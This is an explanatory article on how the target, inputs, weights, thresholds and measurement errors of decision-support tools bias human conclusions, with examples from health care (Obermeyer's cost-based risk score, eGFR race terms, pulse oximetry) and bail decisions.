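# How the inputs and design of decision-support tools bias human conclusions

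## What structural bias is and how it differs from biased training data

A decision-support tool informs a human decision with a score, list, display or recommendation but does not make the decision. It need not involve a computer. A nurse uses one when adding up points for symptoms on a paper checklist and calling a doctor if the total passes a set threshold. An American judge uses one when consulting COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and a doctor uses one when asking a language model to summarise a patient's record and suggest diagnoses. *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2018) describes how, in hiring, lending and bail, an algorithm usually turns facts about each applicant into a number and a person or committee makes the final decision.

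Structural bias is a systematic tilt in people's conclusions that comes from a decision-support tool's target, inputs, reach or presentation. It can occur even when the tool's training data is sound, or when the tool has none. For example, a paper checklist that leaves out an important symptom steers every nurse who uses it in the same direction, even though the committee that wrote it used no training data. Training-data bias, which people usually blame when a tool misleads them, is error that arises because the examples a model learned from are unrepresentative or contain wrong entries. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI in judicial decisions, traces bias to prejudice in historical records, measurement error and groups with too few cases.

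Emory and Grossman (2026) point out in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* that autocorrect is biased towards common spellings and would be useless otherwise. A bias is a flaw only relative to some goal or reference, as *The Gold in Bias* (2026) also argues. For decision support, a natural reference is the conclusion the same person would reach after seeing all the relevant evidence.

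### From target to decision

Designers start with a target, the outcome the tool will predict or rank cases by. A hospital that wants to find patients who are about to get worse might choose death within 30 days or transfer to intensive care, and the tool would identify different patients depending on the choice. Often the outcome that matters isn't reliably recorded, so designers use a proxy, a measurable substitute, such as arrests in place of crimes.

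The input variables are the only information the tool uses to produce its output. The user will know some of the relevant facts they leave out. For example, a doctor can see that a patient is confused, even if the tool has no field for it. Such facts are called the user's private information.

A formula or a trained model then combines the inputs into an output, which may be a probability, a rank, a category or a paragraph of text. If the output is a probability, one standard check is whether the tool is calibrated, meaning that events it gives a 25% chance happen about 25% of the time.

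Designers also decide how to present the output, including its order and how much of it to show at once. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis* gives the example of a screen that displays a positive or negative COVID-19 result so prominently that a reader may miss other important findings in the same image. When a display shows only a small part of a large body of information at a time, people also have difficulty understanding the whole, a problem called the keyhole effect.

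Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a tool's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It produces two kinds of error. An omission error is a failure to act because the tool gave no prompt, as when a pharmacist overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because no alert appeared. A commission error is following a tool's wrong advice despite available evidence against it, as when a pharmacist withholds a safe drug because of a false alert, even though the patient's chart contains proof that the drug is safe.

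Each step on this path uses only what the previous step passed on, except the last, where the person can bring in outside evidence. A well-informed user can therefore sometimes restore a variable that the designers left out, which a good display cannot do. AHRQ PSNet's *Using human factors methods to mitigate bias in artificial intelligence-based clinical decision support* (2025), a notice on a US government patient-safety site, describes bias in training data as well known and bias from a poorly designed interface as less studied.

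### Preexisting, technical and emergent bias

The idea that data are only one source of bias is older than most current tools. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published a taxonomy of bias in computer systems in 1996, and Simon, Wong and Rieder (2020), in *Algorithmic bias and the Value Sensitive Design approach*, summarise its three categories:

- **Preexisting bias** has its roots in institutions, practices and attitudes that were there before the system. It enters through individuals with a large say in the design or through the wider culture, mostly without anyone intending it.
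- **Technical bias** comes from engineering constraints and decisions. Examples are the limits of hardware and software, an algorithm that developers made for some other context, and the attempt to turn qualitative human matters into numbers and categories.
- **Emergent bias** appears in use, typically some time after the designers have finished, because knowledge or values have changed or because the actual users differ from the ones the designers had in mind.

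Structural bias can be technical, preexisting or emergent. Much of it is technical, since somebody had to decide which parts of a messy situation would become variables. But a designer who picks a target based on an unexamined assumption introduces preexisting bias, even if every record is correct. A display designed for specialists can produce emergent bias when a hospital gives it to trainees. Training-data bias is mostly preexisting when the records carry the prejudices of the people who made them. An accidental gap in the sample is harder to classify, but it is probably technical bias.

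Friedman and Nissenbaum reserved the word "bias" for systems that discriminate both systematically and unfairly, but structural bias does not require unfairness. If software leads every intelligence analyst in an office to underrate the same hypothesis, it has structural bias, even though no social group is worse off than another.

Later authors identified more sources of bias. According to Simon and colleagues, Barocas and Selbst (2016) listed problem specification, feature selection and proxy variables alongside training data, and Danks and London (2017) named five forms of algorithmic bias, including training-data bias and misinterpretation by users. The Alan Turing Institute's fairness guidance (2023) also separates data from model design and from implementation. Even so, Simon and colleagues report a concern that research on fairness in machine learning concentrates on preexisting bias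 and neglects technical and emergent bias.

The term "design-time bias" has no settled definition. Here it means structural bias that designers build into a tool before anyone uses it, through choices such as its target, variables, categories and thresholds. Most structural bias is of this kind, but some comes from how the tool is later set up. For example, if a ward moves its alerts to a monitor that nobody watches, staff conclusions are biased by a placement the designers didn't choose.

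### A test that separates the two

Structural bias can usually be distinguished from training-data bias by asking whether more, and more representative, records of the same variables would remove the error. If they would, the error is training-data bias; otherwise, it is structural.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) includes an example of biased training data and one of structural bias. Commercial image-analysis programs have had difficulty classifying the gender of dark-skinned people, possibly because popular collections of facial images contain few dark-skinned faces. If that is the cause, adding more photographs of dark-skinned people should help. In criminal justice, women usually pose a lower risk of later violence than men with similar records, so a score that ignores gender can overstate a woman's risk. Adding more records would not correct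 this if they also left out gender.

There is some mathematics behind the question. Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split a model's expected error for a group *a* into three parts. For a model judged by squared error:

error*ₐ* = N*ₐ* + B*ₐ* + V*ₐ*

V is variance, the error that comes from having learned from one particular finite sample. B is bias in the statistician's narrow sense, the error a model makes on average because its form is too rigid to fit the real pattern. N is noise, the error that would remain even for the best possible predictor working from those variables. Noise sounds like pure chance, but Chen and colleagues treat it as the effect of variables that nobody measured. The gap in error between group 0 and group 1 is then

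|(N₀ − N₁) + (B₀ − B₁) + (V₀ − V₁)|

Collecting more records reduces the variance terms but not the noise terms. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between the groups, no model can close the gap without additional information or a deliberate loss of accuracy.

In principle, an analyst can see this on a graph by training the model on larger and larger samples and plotting the error. Chen and colleagues assume that error falls with the number of records *n* roughly as α*n*^(−β) + δ, where α, β and δ are constants for the model and the group. As *n* grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the error approaches a floor, δ. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the first term tends to dominate at practical sample sizes, which makes the floor hard to estimate. They also leave errors in the recorded outcomes out of their analysis, so the method helps with missing inputs but not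 with a badly chosen target. No graph is needed for the display, because adding training records does not change the layout of the screen.

Two kinds of case are hard to classify as either structural bias or training-data bias, and both involve measurement. The first is the proxy target, such as arrests used to stand in for crimes. If police arrest people more readily in some neighbourhoods than in others, adding more arrest records improves predictions of arrests but not of crimes. Corbett-Davies and Goel call this label bias and discuss it as a problem with the data, while *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats errors in measuring the outcome as one source of what it calls target variable bias. Either classification is defensible. A workable rule is to ask whether recording the same arrests correctly would fix the problem. If it would, because clerks had entered some arrests wrongly, the problem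 is training-data bias. If arrests are a poor proxy for crimes even when every arrest is recorded correctly, the problem is structural. Checking calibration does not reveal this structural problem, because a predictor can be calibrated against a distorted outcome, as simulations in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) illustrate.

Mismeasured inputs are the other borderline case, because new data fixes only some of them. Suppose a thermometer reads two degrees high in every training record and in every later use. The model learns how the high readings relate to the outcome, so the error does no harm. If the hospital replaces the thermometer after training, the old records no longer match the new readings, and fresh records fix the problem. But some measurements lose information permanently. The Alan Turing Institute's *Project Design and Pre-processing Biases* mentions a self-reported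 pain scale that obscures underlying differences between two groups of patients. This case is structural because more answers on the same scale will not recover those differences.

An outsider may not be able to tell whether a tool has structural bias or was trained on biased data. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses how a model's score for an applicant changes when the applicant's apparent gender is changed. The score shifts to the extent that the features that change with gender also carry weight in the prediction. This can happen even when past evaluations were perfectly fair. If women more often have some relevant strength that the features do not capture, the features that vary with gender act as a proxy for it. The resulting pattern often looks just like the effect of prejudiced records, and the paper offers this mechanism as an alternative explanation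 for a gender penalty that people had attributed to biased hiring data.

### A worked example: 1,000 patients

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 patients, and two yes-or-no traits together determine each patient's risk of a heart attack. The designers of the clinic's tool left out one trait, so the tool scores patients only by the other, which divides them into groups A and B. The records are accurate and cover every patient. The clinic treats anyone who scores above 20%.

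| Group | Omitted trait | Patients | True risk | Tool's score | Expected events | Treated using the tool | Treated using both traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | present | 250 | 40% | 25% | 100 | yes | yes |
| A | absent | 250 | 10% | 25% | 25 | yes | no |
| B | present | 100 | 30% | 10% | 30 | no | yes |
| B | absent | 400 | 5% | 10% | 20 | no | no |

The scores are group averages. Group A has 125 expected events among 500 patients, or 25%, and group B has 50 among 500, or 10%. The tool is therefore calibrated, meaning that a quarter of the patients with a score of 25% go on to have an event. Yet the clinic treats 250 people whose risk is only 10% and misses 100 people whose risk is 30%.

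Using the tool, the clinic treats 500 patients, who would have 125 events without treatment. If it considered both traits, it would treat 350 patients, who would have 130 events without treatment. It would drop the 250 low-risk patients in group A, who account for 25 events, and add the 100 high-risk patients in group B, who account for 30. The clinic would therefore treat 150 fewer patients while covering five more expected events. If it had the capacity to treat 500, it could give the remaining 150 places to patients with a 10% risk, and the treated group would then account for 145 events expected without treatment instead of 125.

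More data of the same kind would not fix this. Increasing the number of records for group A from 500 to 50,000 would reduce the standard error of its estimated risk from about 1.9 percentage points to about 0.2. The result would be a more precise estimate of 25%, which is the correct average for the group but is not the risk of any patient in it. A different threshold would not help either. The tool produces only two scores, so the clinic can only treat everyone, group A alone, or nobody.

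The omission does harm when it moves people across the threshold at which somebody acts. If the treatment were so cheap and safe that the clinic offered it to anyone above 3%, all 1,000 patients would get it whether or not the tool included the second trait.

*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) describes a hypothetical risk score deliberately designed to discriminate against black defendants. Black and white defendants reoffend at the same overall rate of 20%, and courts detain anyone whose risk score is above 30%. For black defendants, the score uses prior arrests and other details to separate people into risk levels of 10%, 20% and 40%. For white defendants, it ignores these details and assigns everyone 20%. The scores are calibrated for both races, but only black defendants are detained. The paper also checked actual COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida,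 and found that 60% of white and 61% of black defendants with a score of seven reoffended. That is good calibration, but the hypothetical example shows that calibration cannot establish that scores use the right information. Corbett-Davies and Goel make the same point about redlining, the illegal practice in which a bank judges applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. They add that inexperienced designers can produce similar effects by accidentally leaving out important predictors.

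Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend this to a general result. They define a simple score as one that fixes the values of some variables, ignores the rest, and gives everyone who matches those values the average for those people, as the clinic's tool does. They then consider a selection process, such as college admission, in which fewer members of a disadvantaged group have the features that lead to high scores, although group membership itself has no bearing on merit. Under those conditions, for any simple score that groups together people of different merit, there is a more complex one that is at least as accurate and at least as favourable to the disadvantaged group at every admission rate, and strictly better on both counts at some rate. In their example, a college stops reading essays, so disadvantaged applicants who write excellent essays lose the chance to show it.

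*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* reports that omitting a feature generally creates no disparity between groups when no other bias is present. This is compatible with Kleinberg and Mullainathan's finding, because they assume a disadvantage from the start. Leaving out an informative variable always blurs differences between individuals, but it creates a difference between groups only when there is some further inequality. The clinic's 350 misjudged patients are spread over both of its groups. An auditor who compared predicted with observed rates in A and in B would find perfect agreement, and would have to record the omitted trait to discover the problem.

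## Choosing what the tool predicts and which variables it weighs

The clinic's designers made a mistake with one input variable. Designers make a bigger decision earlier, when they choose what the tool will predict. They then pick candidate variables, weight them, and set the threshold at which somebody acts.

### The target: cost in place of illness

The best-documented case of a badly chosen target comes from American health systems, which use commercial software to find patients for "high-risk care management". Enrolled patients get extra primary care appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. The software is usually proprietary, so outsiders can only guess at why it goes wrong. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), had access to the inputs, outputs and target of one widely used product, along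 with the patients' later medical records.

The study covered 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The tool calculated a risk score from each patient's insurance claims for the previous year, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment. For those above the 55th, it sent the primary care doctor some background and asked whether the patient would benefit from enrolling.

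The program's target was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. Obermeyer and colleagues tested the score *R* against two outcomes, cost and health. For either outcome *Y*, the score is unbiased in their sense if

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White]

that is, if Black and White patients with the same score have the same outcome on average. For cost this was roughly true. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. For health it was false. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a gap of 26.3%. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

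Both results can hold because the hospital's Black patients generated about $1,801 less spending a year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of insurance cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other possible causes, including transport, work and childcare demands, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, an accurate forecast of cost would understate how ill Black patients were.

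To measure the harm, the researchers simulated a fairer cut-off by repeatedly replacing a White patient just above it with a sicker Black patient from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of patients automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

No working program has achieved that figure; the swaps used illnesses that a real program would have to predict. A more realistic test was to train three new models in the same way, each on a different target. The table shows results for the patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, using records held back from training.

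| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the top group nearly doubled from the first row to the last, even though all three models predicted all three outcomes reasonably well. A developer comparing their accuracy would have had little reason to worry about which to choose.

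Doctors did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been chosen at random within each score, keeping each score's actual enrolment rate. Obermeyer and colleagues credit doctors with redressing a small part of the bias, but their P value for the comparison is 0.83, so the difference could easily be due to chance. If doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health in each score band, 26.9% would have been Black.

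The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same pattern. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer worked with the researchers to replace the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the sample, input variables and training process the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

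This last result shows that the bias came mainly from what the program was trying to predict. Past costs were among the inputs in both the original and the repaired version, yet the repair removed most of the bias. Later accounts are less clear about this. AFT's *Addressing Bias in Clinical Algorithms to Advance Health Equity*, an article by clinicians for a trade union's readers, and *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* both describe the fault as the use of past health care as a proxy for need.

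What happened to patients afterwards is much less clear. The 84% comes from a retrained model run on stored records, and in 2019 the researchers and the manufacturer still only hoped to include improvements in a later version. AFT cites their collaboration as a good example of what a developer's openness can achieve, but gives no figures on who has entered care programs since. *Bias in AI systems*, a review of formal and social approaches to the problem, still counts billing codes used as proxies for disease among the common sources of racial bias in health care.

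The manufacturer's original choice to predict cost had some merit. Care programs exist partly to save money, insurers record costs well, and the Society of Actuaries had used cost prediction to judge the ten most widely used tools of this type. The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect target. A diagnosis enters the record only after a patient sees a doctor, so people with poor access to care probably look healthier than they are on that measure too. The sickest patients also may not benefit most from extra nursing. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that health systems assume they do, because estimating how much each patient would benefit is far harder than predicting who will be ill.

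### When one target stands for several goals

Cost was a poor measure of what the hospital wanted. A target can also measure one of the decision-maker's goals well but leave out the others. Economists call the resulting error omitted-payoff bias.

American bail decisions are the standard example. A judge decides whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and by law must base this on what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) trained an algorithm to predict that behaviour and compared its choices with those of judges. They pointed out that the comparison could make the algorithm look better than it was. Judges may care about violent crime in particular, or about racial inequity, and an algorithm that predicts overall crime better than they do could still do worse on those.

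Suppose a tool ranks defendants by their chance of missing a court date. Defendant A has a 30% chance of missing it and a 1% chance of committing a violent offence. For defendant B, the chances are 20% and 8%. The tool ranks A as the greater risk. A judge who considers a violent offence ten times as bad as a missed date would score A at 30 + 10 × 1 = 40 and B at 20 + 10 × 8 = 100, and would worry far more about B. The tool's predictions are correct, and a judge would be misled only by taking "high risk" to cover every outcome the judge cares about.

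One can check for this bias by seeing what happens to the other goals when the tool's ranking replaces the judge's. In simulations by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, releasing defendants according to predicted risk cut crime by up to 24.8% with no change in the number jailed, or cut the jail population by up to 42.0% with no increase in crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the share of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail could fall too. So the bias doesn't seem to explain the gains, at least for the goals the researchers could measure. A judge might also care whether a defendant loses a job or has children at home, which can't be tested with data on arrests and court appearances. The simulations also assume that the algorithm makes the decision, but real judges may not follow its advice.

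De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, also apply the term to cases where the decision itself changes the outcome and nobody has measured by how much. When a child-protection hotline sends a social worker to a home, the visit may reduce the danger to the child. The Allegheny tool predicts later removal into foster care, a target that doesn't capture that benefit and leaves out at-risk children whom the agency could help without removing them. Staff who follow this score too closely could investigate mainly the families they are likely to separate.

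De-Arteaga and colleagues propose training the model partly on the decisions of experienced staff. Their method identifies kinds of case that many different workers have judged the same way, then trains the model on the workers' decisions in those cases and on the recorded outcome in all others. In hotline data, this significantly improved precision on high-risk cases that the usual target had missed. The method depends on agreement being a sign of correctness, but workers who share a prejudice also agree, and De-Arteaga and colleagues concede that the data alone cannot rule out shared prejudice.

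A gap between target and goal can be even harder to spot when the target is human behaviour. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that learns to reproduce a radiologist's on-the-spot diagnoses, when the hospital wants the radiologist's considered judgement. If the radiologist was hurried, the algorithm could score very well by copying the hurried diagnoses.

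### Candidate variables

After choosing what a tool will predict, designers choose which variables it will use. Most tools in everyday medicine use very few. In *Potential for Algorithmic Bias in Clinical Decision Instrument Development*, Obra, Singh and colleagues (2025) examined all 690 clinical decision instruments that the reference website MDCalc listed in March 2023. Doctors use these scores and checklists to diagnose a condition, estimate a prognosis or choose a treatment. The median instrument has five input variables and the largest has 48. Age is the most common variable and appears in 32.6% of the instruments.

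Thirteen of the 690 tools, or 1.9%, use race and ethnicity. Obra and colleagues also single out two variables that seem less likely to cause bias, abdominal pain and family history. Abdominal pain can mislead when the clinician, rather than the patient, rates its severity. Family history can understate the risk for recent immigrants and anyone else without a documented family history. If a form adds a point for having a parent with the disease, a patient who doesn't know gets the same score as one whose parents never had it.

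In 177 of the study's instruments, or 26%, the predicted outcome depended on following patients up after their first visit. For 53 of these, researchers had to phone patients or see them in person, and for another 17 they did this and also searched records. Patients without a phone, transport or a shared language are harder to follow up. The developers of the Canadian CT Head Rule, which helps doctors decide who needs a brain scan after a head injury, left out patients they could not reach, while the developers of a modified stroke scale filled in assumed values.

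None of this shows that any particular instrument gives worse advice to one group. Obra and colleagues call what they found potential bias because they worked from published descriptions and did not test the instruments on patients. They also counted a formula that laboratories run millions of times a year the same as a score that hardly anyone uses. Still, instruments whose outcomes require follow-up outnumber those with a race term by almost fourteen to one, though most of the debate has been about the race terms.

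### Weights

A weight sets how much a variable moves the score. Designers may take weights from a committee's judgement or from a regression, which finds the weights that best fit past records. Many then simplify the weights so that a busy person can add up the score by hand. *Psychological AI*, a paper on designing algorithms around human psychology, describes a "select-regress-and-round" method for predicting which defendants will fail to appear in court, which selects a few useful variables, fits a regression and rounds the weights.

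The argument for rounding the weights is that precise weights often fit chance patterns in the old records that will not recur. Rounded weights are less able to fit these patterns, and they let the judge see how the score was calculated.

Rounding a tool's weights to whole numbers makes its scores less accurate for some people. Suppose a regression gives weights of 1.4 for one past failure to appear, 0.6 for a pending charge and 0.4 for unstable housing. These round to 1, 1 and 0. The first two factors now count equally, although the regression gave the first more than twice the weight of the second, and housing no longer counts at all. Everyone whose main risk factor is housing gets a lower score than the data supports.

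Designers can also bias a tool by giving weight to a variable without scientific justification. AFT describes an American Heart Association score for heart failure that adds risk points for patients who are not Black, and AFT's writers found no scientific justification for this. Black patients with the same symptoms therefore get a lower score, and doctors who rely on it may refer fewer of them to a cardiologist.

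### The threshold

A score changes nothing until somebody decides how high is high enough. In principle the right threshold follows from the harms on either side. Let *p* be a patient's risk, *B* the benefit of treating someone who would otherwise have had the event, and *C* the harm of treating someone who would not. Treatment is worthwhile on average when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*, which is the same as *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

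The clinic that treated everyone above 20% risk was acting as if a needed treatment did four times as much good as an unneeded one did harm. A doctor who thought the ratio was nine to one would want a threshold of 10%. But the printed form labels patients above 20% "high risk", and few doctors will work out the ratio that this threshold implies.

Many thresholds depend instead on how many people a program can take. The hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied enrolled people by percentile, so whether a patient qualified depended on how ill everyone else was. If a few hundred sicker people joined the hospital's rolls, a patient near the threshold would drop below it without getting any better.

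Thresholds influence decisions even when the predictions stay the same. In June 2011 Kentucky began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants whose risk scores fell below a cut-off. The economist Albright used the change as a natural experiment, because judges received the same predictions as before and only the use of recommendations based on them changed. The recommendations raised the rate of these lenient decisions by 50%. Albright's explanation is that judges face milder consequences when someone they release offends if they were following the state's advice. Whoever set the cut-off therefore had considerable influence over who went home, and a slightly higher one would have given judges the same protection when releasing more defendants.

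### Race terms in kidney and lung tests

A race term is a weighted input variable, and it matters most to people close to a threshold. Formulas for kidney function are a clear example because they are public.

Healthy kidneys clear a waste product called creatinine from the blood. Laboratories measure the creatinine and use it to estimate the glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), roughly the volume of blood that the kidneys filter each minute. For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 mg/dl, the CKD-EPI equation of 2009, long a standard in American laboratories, is

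eGFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^(age) × 1.159 if the patient is Black

The final term raises a Black patient's estimate by 15.9%. The replacement equation of 2021 has no race term, and its other numbers are slightly different:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^(age)

An American adult can start accumulating waiting time for a kidney transplant once eGFR falls to 20. The table shows the results of both equations for 50-year-old men at two creatinine levels.

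| Patient | Creatinine | eGFR, 2009 equation | eGFR, 2021 equation | Qualifies in 2009 | Qualifies in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 3.6 | 21.5 | 19.7 | no | yes |
| Not Black | 3.6 | 18.6 | 19.7 | yes | yes |
| Black | 3.4 | 23.1 | 21.1 | no | no |
| Not Black | 3.4 | 19.9 | 21.1 | yes | no |

The Black patient had a creatinine of 3.6, and the race term alone kept him off the list. Under the 2009 equation, he would not have qualified until his creatinine reached about 3.83, while a man who was not Black qualified at about 3.39. Under the 2021 equation, both qualify at about 3.56.

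In spirometry, a patient blows into a machine and the doctor compares the volume with what is normal for someone of that age, height and sex. For decades the software also lowered the expected value for Black patients. Suppose the expected volume is 4.0 litres, the race adjustment takes off 15%, and the doctor looks for disease in anyone below 80% of the expected value. A Black patient who blows 2.9 litres reaches 85% of the adjusted value (3.4 litres) and gets no further tests. Without the adjustment, he reaches 73% and is tested further. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that, to address the underdiagnosis of Black patients, a workshop panel appointed by the American Thoracic Society decided in 2023 against considering race when interpreting lung function.

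### The arguments over removing race

Opponents of race terms argue that they build a false biological category into medicine, and AFT makes this case for both the kidney and lung tests. Designers justified the kidney adjustment by saying that Black people have more muscle and so produce more creatinine, but AFT says they had no evidence for this. In the lung adjustment, they treated race as a stand-in for genetics, although race is a social category. In the example above, a man with one Black and one White parent would have an eGFR of 21.5 or 18.6 depending only on which box he ticks.

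This is a good objection to the designers' explanation but a weaker one to the number itself, because a variable can improve a prediction without causing anything. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, which studies models that leave race out, raises the opposite concern, that removing race could make predictions less accurate for everyone and especially harm minority patients. The example of the clinic's 1,000 patients shows how that can happen when an omitted trait is informative. Obra and colleagues add that a race term, carefully used, can sometimes correct for poorer data about one group.

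Whether accuracy justifies including race in a tool depends on what the tool predicts. If a race term helped a program forecast medical spending, it would only have made the program better at reproducing unequal care. Accuracy is a defence worth considering for kidney formulas, since doctors can measure filtration directly and compare it with each formula's estimate. In spirometry, the race term changes the standard against which a measurement is compared, but not the measurement itself. If Black people in the reference group had smaller lung volumes partly because of polluted air, dangerous work or bad housing, which AFT lists among the causes worth investigating, the adjusted standard would describe that group correctly but still hide the damage. Choosing between standards would require finding out which better predicts breathlessness, illness or death, because measuring the patient's lungs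 more precisely would not show which is better.

The new equation does shift some harm to others. In the last row of the kidney table, a man who is not Black and has a creatinine of 3.4 qualified under the old equation but no longer does, because refitting a single formula to everyone puts the estimate between the two old ones. His loss is real, but it's hard to call it an injustice when the old formula let him qualify at a lower creatinine than a Black man of the same age.

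Removing the race term can also hurt the patients it was meant to help. AFT notes that lung test results influence whether a cancer patient is offered surgery and how much lung the surgeon removes. The lower figure of 73% helps the patient who blew 2.9 litres when his doctor is looking for disease, but if he later needs part of a lung removed, it makes him look less fit for the operation than 85% did. A hospital that drops the race term but keeps its surgical cut-offs could end up turning away more Black patients.

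The evidence for removing race terms is stronger for some decisions than for others, and it gives little support to removing them without changing anything else. The cost-predicting program had no race variable, yet it still ranked Black patients behind healthier White ones. For a patient near a threshold, it is usually better to measure what race was being used to estimate. In kidney disease, that can mean a direct test of filtration or a second blood marker, cystatin C, which depends less on muscle than creatinine does.

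## Information the tool cannot reach

A cystatin C test helps a kidney patient only if somebody orders it and the result reaches the formula. The same goes for any input variable, however well the designers chose it. Information can fail to reach a tool in four ways:

- Nobody recorded the fact.
- Somebody recorded it, but with an error that is larger for some groups of people than for others.
- The fact is in the record only because a clinician already suspected the problem.
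- The fact reaches the tool only if the user thinks to enter it.

### Facts nobody recorded

As with the clinic's omitted trait, a tool gives the same score to people who differ only in a fact that nobody recorded. Suppose a hospital's tool has no field for confusion, and let *x* stand for the values it does have. Then

P(event | *x*) = P(event | *x*, confused) × P(confused | *x*) + P(event | *x*, not confused) × P(not confused | *x*)

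The hospital's records can be used to estimate the left side, but none of the terms on the right. Suppose two hospitals each have 1,000 patients who all score 20%. At one, confusion doesn't affect risk, and every patient has a 20% risk. At the other, half the patients are confused and have a 35% risk, while the other half have a 5% risk. Both hospitals would have 200 events on average, and their records would look the same.

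Accuracy measured on recorded data therefore cannot reveal the gap. Such measures compare scores with recorded outcomes, so they give the same result at both hospitals, even though a doctor at the second could do much better than the tool by talking to each patient for a minute.

Outcomes can go unrecorded too. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested a tool that predicts sepsis, a condition in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs. They counted a patient as a case only if staff had given antibiotics and ordered a culture, a test for microbes in blood or another body fluid. As they acknowledge, this leaves out patients with untreated sepsis, so an alert for such a patient counts as a false alarm.

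An invented example shows how this can reverse a comparison between two tools. A hospital has 100 patients with sepsis, of whom doctors treat 80 and miss 20. Both tools flag 48 of the treated patients and 100 patients who don't have sepsis. Tool 2 also flags 15 of the patients the doctors missed.

| | Tool 1 | Tool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged, according to the records | 48 of 80 (60%) | 48 of 80 (60%) |
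| Sepsis cases flagged, in truth | 48 of 100 (48%) | 63 of 100 (63%) |
| Correct alerts, according to the records | 48 of 148 (32%) | 48 of 163 (29%) |
| Correct alerts, in truth | 48 of 148 (32%) | 63 of 163 (39%) |

Tool 2 is much better than tool 1, and its advantage comes entirely from the patients who most needed an alert. However, tool 1 looks slightly better in the records.

Sometimes information becomes available too late for the tool to use. Wong and colleagues tested a sepsis tool whose developer advises against relying on its scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30.1% of sepsis cases met the definition within that hour without a blood count, so the researchers had to exclude them. At the threshold they chose, the tool flagged 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all cases.

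### Readings that are wrong more often for some patients

A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and uses light to estimate how much oxygen the blood is carrying. Measuring oxygen directly in blood drawn from an artery is more reliable. Comparisons of the two methods show that oximeters tend to overestimate oxygen in patients with darker skin. The danger is occult hypoxemia, in which the oximeter shows a normal value although the patient is short of oxygen. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* gives the general definition as a true saturation below 88% with an oximeter reading above 92%.

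*Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children* compared 9,023 pairs of measurements from 1,061 patients. On average, the oximeter read 4.3 percentage points too high for Black children and 3.5 points too high for White children. Although these averages differ by only 0.8 points, the rate of occult hypoxemia, low blood oxygen that the oximeter misses, was 9.6% for Black children and 5.8% for White children. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists a study of 26,603 intensive care patients in which the rates were 6.2% for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients. Most of these studies rely on self-reported race, which is a rough guide to skin colour.

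The error does harm when a treatment rule relies on the reading. Suppose a hospital gives a drug once a patient's oximeter reading falls to 94%. Two patients start with a true saturation of 97%, and each loses one point every six hours. The first patient's oximeter reads one point high, so he gets the drug after 24 hours, when his true saturation is 93%. The second patient's reads three points high, so he gets it after 36 hours, when his true saturation is 91% and he is sicker than the first patient was.

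Something like this seems to have happened during the COVID-19 pandemic, when eligibility for some treatments depended on oxygen levels. *Clinical Outcomes Associated With Overestimation of Oxygen Saturation by Pulse Oximetry* reports that overestimation delayed recognition that Black and Hispanic patients were eligible. The evidence came from an earlier study by the same group, which used a statistical model to predict arterial oxygen, so it is weaker than a direct comparison. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes* warns that a falsely normal reading can also lead doctors to reduce treatment or discharge a patient too soon.

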